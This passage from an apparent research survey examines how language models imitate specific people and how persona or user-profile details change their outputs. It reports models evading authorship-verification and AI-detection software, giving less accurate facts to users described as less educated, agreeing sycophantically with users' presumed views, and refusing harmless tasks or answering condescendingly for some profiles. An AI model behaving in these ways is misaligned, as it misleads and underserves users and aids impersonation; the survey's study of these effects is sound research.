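Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, even when the prompt forbade this. When the researchers compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 identical sentences. In one case, a reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini just replaced the company's name with "the developers". A distance between vectors doesn't show whether a model has learned someone's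 habits or copied their sentences. The other models generally reused phrases less than the reviewers themselves did.

For five of the six models, people whose reviews were most alike were the easiest to imitate. An unusual style made no reliable difference.

More strategic attacks might succeed more often. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which such attacks, using open models, fooled verification software up to 78 per cent of the time.

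### What fine-tuning changes

Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuned models, which might lack the habits that make prompted models' text detectable. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested both kinds of model against writers from leading American creative writing programmes, with each producing excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. When the models had only a prompt with examples, readers trained in writing strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the same readers chose its version as closer to the author's style about 74 per cent of the time. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models.

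The fine-tuned model had whole books to learn from, though, and it beat other imitators rather than the authors themselves. Evading an AI detector is also easier than passing authorship verification, because the text only has to look as if some human wrote it.

Results were less encouraging in a study of a private individual's writing, where models learned to sound less like a machine but not much more like the person. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, took 487 paragraphs from one researcher's scientific papers and had three models paraphrase them into machine-sounding prose, then used LoRA to fine-tune small Qwen2.5 models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. On new paragraphs, five language models rated the rewritten text 22 per cent less AI-like than the paraphrases. But a classifier gave it a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the researcher's own writing, and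 a measure based on sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation barely changed. This was a hard case because the training papers were co-written and no model had more than 7 billion parameters, and the study covers only one writer.

Fine-tuning can also lead to copying, because a person's texts teach a model what they write about along with how they write. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, try to separate the two. They first rewrite the person's texts as plain statements and train a temporary LoRA adapter on those. The adapter shows which directions in the model's internal vectors mainly carry content. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The method then replaces each internal vector x with

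x′ = x − VVᵀx,

which removes the part of x that lies along them. A second adapter, trained on the original texts, has to rely on what remains. The paper reports closer matches in style and less memorized text than with competing methods.

### When readers and software disagree

General readers accepted much of the text that the detector flagged. Chakrabarty and colleagues also showed the excerpts to 516 college-educated people, who had no clear preference between the prompted models and the human writers when judging which followed the author's style more faithfully. These readers also barely agreed with one another, so many may have been guessing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that readers gave in what appears to be the same experiment. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice,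 imagery and sentence structure.

In IMPersona, even acquaintances often accepted the best model as the real person, though they saw only a few messages. In the forensic test on tweets, the software compared about 2,000 words of known writing with 500 words of disputed text. A few short messages would probably be too little text for it to give a conclusive result.

The software also misses things that a friend would notice. Zeng and Nini removed emoji from the text messages and tweets and normalized drawn-out spellings such as "soooo", so an imitation with the wrong emoji could pass. Whether the software or a human reader is the more important test depends on the use. A fraudulent message only has to convince its recipient for a few minutes, whereas a forged email in a court case may have to withstand a detailed comparison with everything the person wrote.

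### Opinion, memory and style

Stylometry can't show whether a twin's text matches the person's opinions or memories. TwinVoice, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, scores content separately from style and labels each test item with the abilities it requires, such as memory or tone. The items come from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and eight novels.

In one version of the test, the model picks the person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 54 per cent of the time for microblogs, 84 per cent for Telegram and 90 per cent for the novels, which are in the public domain and probably in its training data. On 50 microblog items, GPT-5 scored 60 per cent and human annotators averaged 64 per cent, a difference of two items.

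Across all the tests, models did best on items that depended on wording or opinion and worst on items that depended on tone or memory. The paper's abstract lists sentence structure instead of tone. Since one item can call for several abilities, a low score for tone doesn't prove that the model got the tone wrong. Still, the result fits the complaints of friends who recognized someone's vocabulary in a twin's messages but not their temperament.

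*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compares imitations with what people actually said in interviews. It uses interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person, and keeps the most recent fifth for testing. Its measures cover the content of answers, contradictions with known facts, the Big Five traits the answers suggest, and multiple-choice questions about the person. None measures wording directly, and software had already removed hesitations and repaired broken sentences in the transcripts.

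GPT-4.1 answered 85.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt gave only the person's name, and 89.3 per cent when it also included 1,000 of the person's earlier answers. A private individual's name alone would presumably give the model almost no useful information, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work for Ilse.

The models contradicted the record most often on questions about social identity, such as a person's background and roles, at 16 to 23 per cent, compared with under 3.5 per cent on motives and values. A vague remark about wanting to help people rarely contradicts anything in the record, unlike a wrong birthplace, so the lower figure doesn't mean the models understood people's values better.

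Giving a model the person's 100 most relevant earlier answers generally preserved personality better than giving it 1,000 in chronological order, but the 1,000 answers led to fewer contradictions. Fine-tuning involved a similar trade-off. Compared with putting 100 earlier answers in the prompt, training a separate LoRA adapter for each person on the small model Qwen3-8B raised the personality match from 74.8 to 77.8 per cent, but also raised contradictions from 13.8 to 16.6 per cent.

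### Language models as judges of style

The InterviewSim scores, apart from the multiple-choice results, come from language models acting as judges, and different judges gave very different scores. For the same answers from the name-only prompt, GPT-4o found contradictions in 7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20 per cent. The judges also disagreed about which method was better. Adding 1,000 earlier answers raised the personality match from 71.0 to 75.6 per cent according to GPT-4o, but lowered it from 79.4 to 69.8 per cent according to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

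Li and colleagues also had people compare pairs of answers with the real one. People agreed with the judge's choice 94 per cent of the time when its scores for the two answers were three points apart on the five-point scale, but only 46 per cent of the time when they were one point apart. The methods' average scores differ by less than half a point. Averaging over 30,000 answers cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference in the judge's scoring.

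In TwinVoice, GPT-5 as judge agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another, though on only 50 items for each kind of judgement. But its score from 1 to 5 combines opinion, logic and style, so a reply with the right opinion in the wrong voice could get the same score as one with the opposite fault. GPT-5 was also among the models being graded, and Wang and colleagues warn that language models may favour their own writing. This is a particular problem for judging style, because the judge may overlook assistant-like habits that an imitation should avoid.

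Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, replace the judge's opinion of style with a simple verifier that compares runs of four characters. They measure how easily it can tell simulated speakers apart, S(model), and how easily it can tell human speakers apart, S(people). The score is

1 − |S(model) − S(people)| / S(people).

A simulation loses points if its speakers all sound alike, and also if they are more distinctive than real people. The smallest Qwen3 model's speakers were too distinctive. The personas in these tests were short lists of traits, so the score measures only whether each speaker has a consistent, humanlike voice. To test a digital twin, researchers could compare its messages with the person's own, using the similarity among the person's real messages as the reference. A twin that opened every message with "Yo bruh" would then lose points for being too consistent.

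## Experiments that change the wording or the facts of a persona description

To find out which part of a persona description makes an imitation good or bad, researchers keep the model and the question the same and change either the wording or the facts of the description. Comparing a twin with its person shows only how good the imitation is.

### Nine ways to assign the same identity

Lutz and colleagues sampled 47 papers and sorted their prompts by how they give the model its role and how they signal the person's identity. For the role, 30 papers used the direct form ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and four used an interview. In the interview form, the prompt includes questions about gender and ethnicity with their answers, and the model answers the next question. To signal identity, a prompt can use a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"),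 an ordinary phrase ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'").

Combining these options gives nine types of prompt. The researchers wrote each type in two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", to see how much rewording alone matters. They tested five open models on 15 groups, formed from five racial or ethnic categories and three genders. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt and group, and answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as members of eight of the groups.

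In the written texts, the researchers counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people or men). For example, Black personas often mentioned "resilience" and "strength", and Middle Eastern personas often mentioned "faith". A high count suggests stereotyping, because there is little evidence that anyone could sort real people's self-descriptions by race and gender alone. For the survey, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the real group's. Random answers gave a distance of 0.25.

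The table shows the change in each measure when a name replaces the ordinary phrase, when an interview replaces "You are", and when the second phrasing replaces the first. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Marked words: name | Marked words: interview | Marked words: rephrasing | Survey distance: name | Survey distance: interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +1.1 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
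| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.4 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +1.0 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +1.8 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

The effects on marked words are large. When Llama 3.3 70B describes itself as a Hispanic man, the regression behind these figures predicts about 32 marked words with the direct form and the ordinary phrase, 18 if a surname replaces the phrase, and 6 if an interview also replaces the direct form. The last figure assumes that the two effects add up.

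The evidence on survey answers is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The interview format brought the answers of four of the five models significantly closer to real opinion, but using names significantly improved only OLMo 2 32B and made Llama 3.1 8B significantly worse. The interview's benefit was also modest. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model, it reduced the average distance from real opinion from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group, and left it at about 0.14 when the prompt gave a name. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma mostly did no better than random answers, whatever the prompt. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on a single option, although real groups are divided on most questions.

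The prompt format could also change the language of the answer. Although all the prompts were in English, 98.8 per cent of OLMo 2 32B's self-descriptions were in another language when the prompt told it to "think of" a Hispanic person, compared with none when the same ethnic term appeared in an interview.

A drawback of the interview format is that it led some models to drop the role more often and answer as an AI assistant. For certain combinations of prompt and group, Gemma did so every time. Lutz and colleagues excluded these texts from the analysis. This may have made Gemma's interview results look better than they should, because a word is less likely to reach statistical significance when there are fewer texts.

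Plain rephrasing significantly changed the number of marked words in only one model. It almost always mattered less than names or the interview format, but it had a larger effect than the interview format on how varied Gemma's texts were. Lutz and colleagues write that rephrasing mattered less in every case.

### Whether a name is the same information

"You are" and "Act as" are two wordings of one instruction. "Ms. Hernandez" and "a Hispanic woman" are harder to treat as equivalent, because the name leaves the model to guess the group:

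p(answer | name) = Σ p(group | name) · p(answer | group, name),

where the sum runs over all the groups she might belong to. Suppose a model mentions "heritage" in 70 per cent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic women and 10 per cent of those for other women. If it puts the chance that Ms. Hernandez is Hispanic at 0.8, the share for her will be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) The output looks less stereotyped, but only because the model is less sure who she is.

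A name can also add information. The study's Asian surnames included Nguyen, Kim and Patel, which point to particular countries, as "Asian" does not. Its surnames for Black Americans included Jeanbaptiste, and one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. The researchers also pooled the texts for ten names in each group, so a word typical of the Nguyens but not the Patels is less likely to count as marked for the whole group. They checked that pooling didn't explain the greater variety of the texts, but report no such check for marked words.

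*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Salvatore Giorgi and colleagues in which stating a person's attributes worked better than implying them with a name. But those attributes included political ideology and substance use, which a name hardly conveys, so replacing a stated group with a name is best treated as a change of content. The interview format is a fairer test of wording because it can give the same facts in the same terms.

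### A two-by-two test

To separate the effect of the person from the effect of the phrasing, a researcher needs at least two people and two wordings, in all four combinations. Take the two invented nurses again, Ilse, who cycles to work, and her colleague, who drives forty kilometres. Each has a description in prose and one in list form, with the same facts in both. The model has to state her support for the road charge from 0 to 100, and the invented answers are:

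| | Prose | List | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse, who cycles | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| Her colleague, who drives | 62 | 42 | 52 |
| Average | 70 | 56 | 63 |

The effect of the person is the difference between the row averages, 74 − 52 = 22 points. The effect of the wording is the difference between the column averages, 70 − 56 = 14 points. A careless researcher who described Ilse in prose and her colleague in a list would find a difference of 78 − 42 = 36 points and might attribute all of it to the commute. With the formats swapped, the difference would be only 8 points.

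The two effects also interact. The nurses differ by 16 points in prose but by 28 in list form, so the format affects how strongly the model responds to the facts. To see how much each part matters, write every answer as

answer = 63 ± 11 (person) ± 7 (wording) ± 3 (interaction).

Squaring the three numbers gives 121, 49 and 9, so the person accounts for 68 per cent of the variance, the wording for 27 and the interaction for 5.

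Real answers also vary from run to run, so each cell should be an average. If single answers have a standard deviation of 8 points and each cell averages 16 runs, the effect of the person has a standard error of 8/√16, or 2 points, and the interaction, which is a difference between two differences, has a standard error of 4 points. Studies large enough to detect the main effects can therefore miss an interaction.

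Analysts can also leave out the interaction between persona and prompt format. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested every combination of their ADHD personas, three equivalent prompt formats and seven models, but their formula for splitting the variance has no term for this interaction. It therefore counts part of the six-point difference between formats for the moderate persona as residual variance.

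*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows why one wording per person isn't enough. Two language models each rewrote the same complaints in the voices of different personas, and a system called Jev estimated how likely each complaint was to merit money. Persona effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for only about 1.6 per cent of the variance within a complaint. Another 39 per cent came from differences between personas that changed with the rewriting model, mostly accidents of paraphrase. With only one set of rewrites, the researchers could not have told those accidents from effects of the persona. The study is about judging people who complain, not imitating them, but a study of twins with one description per person can't separate the effects of wording from those of the persona either.

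Human answers are still needed to show which version is better. Suppose the real Ilse answers 85 and her colleague 55. The prose descriptions give the right average, 70, but only about half the real difference between them. The list gives nearly the right difference, but its average is 14 points too low. A pollster would choose the prose, while someone building a twin might prefer the list and correct the average afterwards.

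### Adding detail

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied how much the persona description contained. They took profiles that a language model had written for five invented people and cut each one down to little more than age, gender and occupation. DeepSeek-V3 then answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire 300 times with each version.

The researchers measured consistency using the Mahalanobis distance between each set of scores and the average of the 300. This distance scales each deviation by the overall spread of the scores. Relative to its mean, it varied 9 to 27 per cent less with the full profiles. But if the researchers calculated the spread separately for each version, doubling every deviation would leave the distance unchanged, so the result would be weak evidence of how much the answers varied.

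Their clustering test is more informative. For each pair of people, software sorted the 600 sets of scores into two groups without labels showing whose they were. The adjusted Rand index is 1 if the sorting is perfect and about 0 if it is no better than chance. With the short profiles, the index was already above 0.95 for four of the five pairs. For the fifth pair, whose personalities were the most alike, it rose from 0.08 with the short profiles to 0.92 with the full ones. A line each may be enough to distinguish very different people, such as a retired soldier and a young dancer, but similar people, such as two nurses of the same age, need much more. This matters when imitating private individuals, who often resemble many other people.

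But the test shows only that the model could distinguish between two invented people. Invented people have no real answers to compare with the model's, and a model can be consistently wrong about someone. Shortening a real person's interview would allow a stricter test, because researchers could check the model's answers against the person's own.

Bai and colleagues compared groups of 600 simulated people with human data on the average score for each trait at different ages. The table gives the distance between the simulated and human curves.

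| Personas | All five traits | Extraversion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from census data | 70.25 | 21.05 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer honestly | 63.45 | 24.39 |
| Written as stories of at least 2,000 words | 51.21 | 30.80 |
| Characters from literature | 23.75 | 13.77 |

From the first column, the researchers propose a "scaling law" in which more detailed and realistic profiles produce more human personalities. Four points are little evidence for a law, and the steps between them differ in kind. The first step added an instruction without changing the profiles, while the last replaced the people with literary characters the model had probably read about in training. Extraversion also moved away from the human curve until that last step, although the paper describes it as improving with the stories. More detail may well help, but this comparison can't separate its effect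 from that of changing the characters.

### Changing one fact at a time

A researcher can change a single attribute of a persona instead of adding many details at once. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) mainly asked Llama 3.3 70B to imagine a traveller's next 12 months and assign a probability to each of 300 American airports as a destination. The traveller belonged to one of five age groups and had one of four levels of education.

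They compared the resulting distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that share no destinations.

Replacing "a traveller" with a persona gave a divergence of 0.13. Changing the persona's age but not its education gave 0.33, and changing its education but not its age gave 0.26. For scale, if there were only two airports, switching from a 75–25 preference to a 25–75 one would give a divergence of 0.13.

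These figures include random variation between runs. When Huang and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, consecutive answers differed by 0.08 to 0.19 on average, mostly because of rarely chosen airports. The effect of including a persona is no larger than that, so it may be partly or entirely noise, unless the researchers averaged many runs before comparing. The effects of age and education are larger than the noise but probably include some of it.

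The persona made little systematic difference to summary measures such as how concentrated the choices were. Age could still have a real effect on which cities were chosen, since a traveller can prefer Orlando to Denver without having stronger preferences overall. Switching between Llama models of different sizes changed the distributions by 0.36 to 0.50, but the lower figure is not clearly larger than the effect of age.

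The study can't show whether the model overreacts or underreacts to age, because it has no data from real travellers. It also doesn't allow a direct comparison between the effects of changing the facts and changing the phrasing, because the researchers report how much five paraphrases of the prompt changed the summary measures, but not the divergence between the distributions.

### When a few facts count for too much

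*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) suggests that models often overreact to facts about a person. The researchers built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those people and compared the answers with the participants' own.

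The attributes in the description explained 19 per cent of the variance in the participants' answers. Among the simulated respondents, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62 per cent of the human variance for Gemini and 47 per cent for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times as much as among the participants. For example, many nurses who cycle would support a road charge, but some would oppose it because they have a disabled parent or dislike the mayor. The models responded as if being a nurse and cycling almost determined a person's answer.

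The researchers also estimated the typical human answer for each profile. Gemini's answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, while the participants' own answers correlated with it at 0.44. But the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular people they were supposed to imitate, well below the 0.44 that a model would have reached by giving exactly the estimated typical answer for each profile.

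Running the same prompt again doesn't restore the missing individuality. The variance across repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the human variance that the profile left unexplained. More random variation wouldn't help, because individual opinions, such as Ilse's dislike of the mayor, are facts about particular people.

Suchecki and Florès withheld some facts to find out which ones the models relied on. Facts about personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The fact closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence. When they withheld the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation due to the persona, and the remaining facts compensated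 for only 14 to 19 per cent of that loss.

Participants sometimes misread questions or change their minds, and this error makes them look less predictable than they are. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison assuming that as little as half of the variance in human answers was reliable, and the gap remained.

If a few facts dominate, the choice of facts matters more than their number. Fröhling and colleagues compared ways of choosing five facts for each question, using six open models and four large surveys from Germany and the United States. Facts that correlated with the answers in the survey data gave better results than facts that a language model picked as important. Most of the models were also inconsistent in their picks. The most consistent, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the same fact first in 58 per cent of repeated runs.

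Personas worked better on questions that divided people than on questions where nearly everybody agreed, while the generic model showed the opposite pattern. This makes sense because a description can help only where people differ. But the study evaluated the distribution of answers across the whole sample, so it doesn't show that individual simulated people gave the right answers.

Choosing which passages to give the model is harder when the goal is to imitate one person. Retrieval favours passages close in meaning to the question, and these may contain the kind of fact that already has too much influence. The model may then present a single complaint Ilse made about traffic as a firm conviction.

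### Names and favourite colours

It is easiest to test whether a model ignores irrelevant facts on questions with a correct answer, where any change in accuracy is a fault. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. They defined robustness as the result for the worst of these irrelevant personas:

robustness = minimum of [accuracy with persona − accuracy without persona].

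Models did significantly worse with the worst persona than with no persona in 14 to 59 per cent of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. For a model unaffected by these details, the figure would be zero.

Looking only at the worst case inflates these figures. If each of 12 names independently has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a falsely significant drop, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.975¹² = 26 per cent of tasks. With six colours the figure is 14 per cent, the same as the lowest rate in the study, which a small Qwen model had for colours. But chance can't explain the rate of 59 per cent, and irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average across all the tasks. Larger models were no more robust than small ones.

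Relevant facts often had surprisingly small effects. On average, each additional level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and each step towards more specialized expertise raised it by 0.8.

In later work, expert personas helped on some tasks and hurt on others. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model it was an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that the shortest persona lowered it least. On open-ended tasks, long expert personas improved the results in five of eight categories, including writing and role-play. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can't capture such effects. It compares answers to the same task with and without a persona and checks, among other things, whether the persona leads the model to add specific,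 unsupported claims about the world. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that irrelevant details about the person asking can also lower accuracy.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to digital twins. The personas of Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a single attribute each, such as a name or a favourite colour, so the model had no other information about the person. In a two-hour interview, a favourite colour is one detail among thousands and may have less influence. But a long record also contains far more irrelevant details, and on questions of opinion nobody can detect the harm they do by checking for wrong answers. A direct test would change one trivial fact in a full-length description and compare the resulting change in opinions with the variation between identical runs.

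### Why stability is not enough

A model that ignores everything about a person will also ignore irrelevant details such as her favourite colour. A generic model that always answered 70 on the road charge would pass any test of stability, and so would a caricature that always answered 100 for the cyclist and 0 for the driver. Only comparing their answers with the real difference of 30 points between the two women shows that both are wrong.

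Changing a persona description can't affect a model that isn't given one, but that model's answers can still vary. In the ADHD study, self-reports from models with no persona description had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across models and runs, compared with 1.5 for the low persona and 2.6 for the high one. A clear description can make a model's answers more consistent as well as more distinctive.

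The conflict between stability and responsiveness also appeared when Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make models ignore irrelevant persona details. They tested three methods: stating in the prompt that such details should not affect the quality of the answer, having the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in character, and combining the two. Robustness improved only in the two largest models, which had at least 70 billion parameters, while smaller models often did worse than before.

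Having the models answer first and revise afterwards also made them respond less to facts that should have mattered, such as having little education. The researchers suspect that the models anchored on their first answer. A persona with only primary schooling should get some questions wrong, but a model that has already given the right answer tends to keep it. A twin built this way would change its answers less when someone reworded its description, partly because it would stay closer to the generic model.

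## Experiments that change what a model is told about its user

Facts about Ilse, the invented nurse, can change a model's answers even when the model isn't imitating her. For example, she might ask an assistant whether she can drink alcohol with a painkiller. The assistant may have a user profile that gives her age, her job and what she said about doctors last week. Researchers can change this profile without changing her question.

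### How a profile reaches the model

Users can write a profile themselves in some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, which has a "custom instructions" field for background about the user. ChatGPT can also save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT conducted for its developer, OpenAI, reports that the most common saved memory was the user's name and that the assistant had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats.

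*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants usually paste the whole list of saved memories into the system prompt, the hidden text at the start of a conversation. A model asked to convert litres into gallons therefore also reads, for example, that the user is a nurse and has no car.

Even without a written profile or saved memories, a user's spelling, word choice and earlier questions hint at their age, origin or schooling, and a model may respond to these hints.

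### Changing the user and keeping the question

The standard experiment compares

p(answer | question) with p(answer | question, user profile),

or compares the answers under two different profiles. Some differences are harmless or useful. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, a 2023 study, ChatGPT had to name things from a definition. It chose the American word, such as "apartment" for "flat", 93 per cent of the time when told that the user spoke American English and 91 per cent when told that the user spoke British English.

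A single pair of answers shows little, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the user with a woman's name will get teaching projects and the user with a man's name will get engineering ones, which looks like stereotyping, but the reverse will happen equally often. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which gives zero in this case.

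*Poli-Bias* (2026) varies the user's nationality and similarly separates answers that shift towards the user's country from those that shift away from it or differ in no particular direction. Only the first kind counts as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

### Factual answers

An assistant can reasonably adapt its explanations to a user's schooling, but it should give every user the same facts. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. On 1,000 science exam questions,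 only Claude showed strong evidence of a drop in accuracy for less educated users.

The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that people who rate answers during training may reward answers that confirm their own mistaken beliefs. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less informed. But a language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers concede that these were caricatures. The model's accuracy might fall less, or not at all, for a real person with little schooling.

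Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people and followed each one with the same questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. For the yes-or-no questions, they recorded the probabilities that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to each answer.

In some of these areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Both models were less likely to answer that women and non-binary users qualified for a benefit, although eligibility didn't depend on gender. Older users got more conservative answers to factual questions about politics.

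Any such change in a factual answer is a harm, but the average shifts were small. For gender and ethnicity, they were around 0.1 in log odds or less, and a shift of 0.1 would move a probability of 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. Even small shifts can be statistically significant with thousands of conversations per question. Larger shifts in opposite directions on individual questions may cancel out in the averages. However, the researchers chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, where any influence is likely to have the most effect.

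According to the paper's title, the cause is the way people talk, but the study can't separate that from what they talk about. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and in many of the chats people were originally told to discuss their values or something controversial. Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, so differences by ethnicity may partly be differences by region.

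Saved conversations can also mislead a model about facts unrelated to the user. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on factual questions after adding a user's history by one of four methods. The models answered between 9 and 40 per cent of the questions correctly. When the researchers removed the history's influence inside the network, accuracy rose to about 80 per cent in most cases, so the models had evidently known many of the answers. The gap is so large that the test probably concentrates on questions where history lowers accuracy most.

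In another simulation, smaller models played students who learned facts by talking to a larger model, which played the teacher. The students' accuracy was 10.5 per cent lower on average when the teacher had a user history. This shows that errors can spread through a conversation, though a human student might have noticed some of them.

### Advice

Advice often has no single right answer, so it is harder to tell when a profile has done harm. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adding a student's chat history or a memory profile condensed from it. The conflicts came from Reddit posts, and other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as over-agreeable only if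 it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

The table gives the share of over-agreeable replies without any context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
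| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A short profile affected the first three models much more than the full conversations it came from did. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Testing the instruction with an empty profile would have helped settle this. Llama's over-agreeable replies also rose by 15 points after unrelated synthetic conversations, so part of its increase had nothing to do with the student.

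This kind of agreement is probably harmful, since someone who asks "Was I wrong?" learns nothing from a model that always answers no. Other changes in advice are harder to judge. Kearney and colleagues found that both models were more likely to tell most groups of non-White users to seek medical attention for the same symptoms, which could mean better care or needless appointments. The models also suggested slightly different starting salaries for people with identical qualifications, with a maximum difference of just over $400.

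Eloundou and colleagues looked for stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, in replies to real ChatGPT prompts. They changed only the user's name and had a language model compare the replies. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for random prompts, though it exceeded 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. They found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity. Their method can also detect when one group gets simpler language than another. Simple language helps a beginner who asks for it, but a model shouldn't use it because of the user's name.

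### Refusals

In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused these users more often than usual. Claude declined to answer exam questions on subjects such as nuclear power and female health for some less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for others.

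The researchers also read the refusals and judged that about 44 per cent of those Claude gave to less educated users were condescending, patronizing or mocking. Some of these may have been failed role-play. One reply began with a stage direction about speaking in broken English, as though Claude had mistaken the user's biography for a persona it was meant to play.

More recent models can still refuse requests because of a user's profile. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of models carrying out tasks for a user. Adding a short biography and a mention of a mental health condition tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, which may protect the user or other people. But several models also refused harmless tasks more often, so users who disclose a condition could lose ordinary help.

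Refusal rates depend heavily on the model. Without any profile, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 per cent of the harmless tasks and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 demographic personas on 16 models. They likewise found that the model and the task strongly affected unjustified refusals, and that the personas mattered less in more capable models. A persona prompt differs somewhat from a user profile, but the result suggests that the effect of profiles on refusals may also shrink as models become more capable.

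### Agreement with the user's presumed politics

A model can agree with an opinion the user has stated or with one it expects the user to hold. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events, each with evidence for both sides of an American policy dispute. The prompt could include a profile of one of nine political types, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three models, two of which were among the 13, rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

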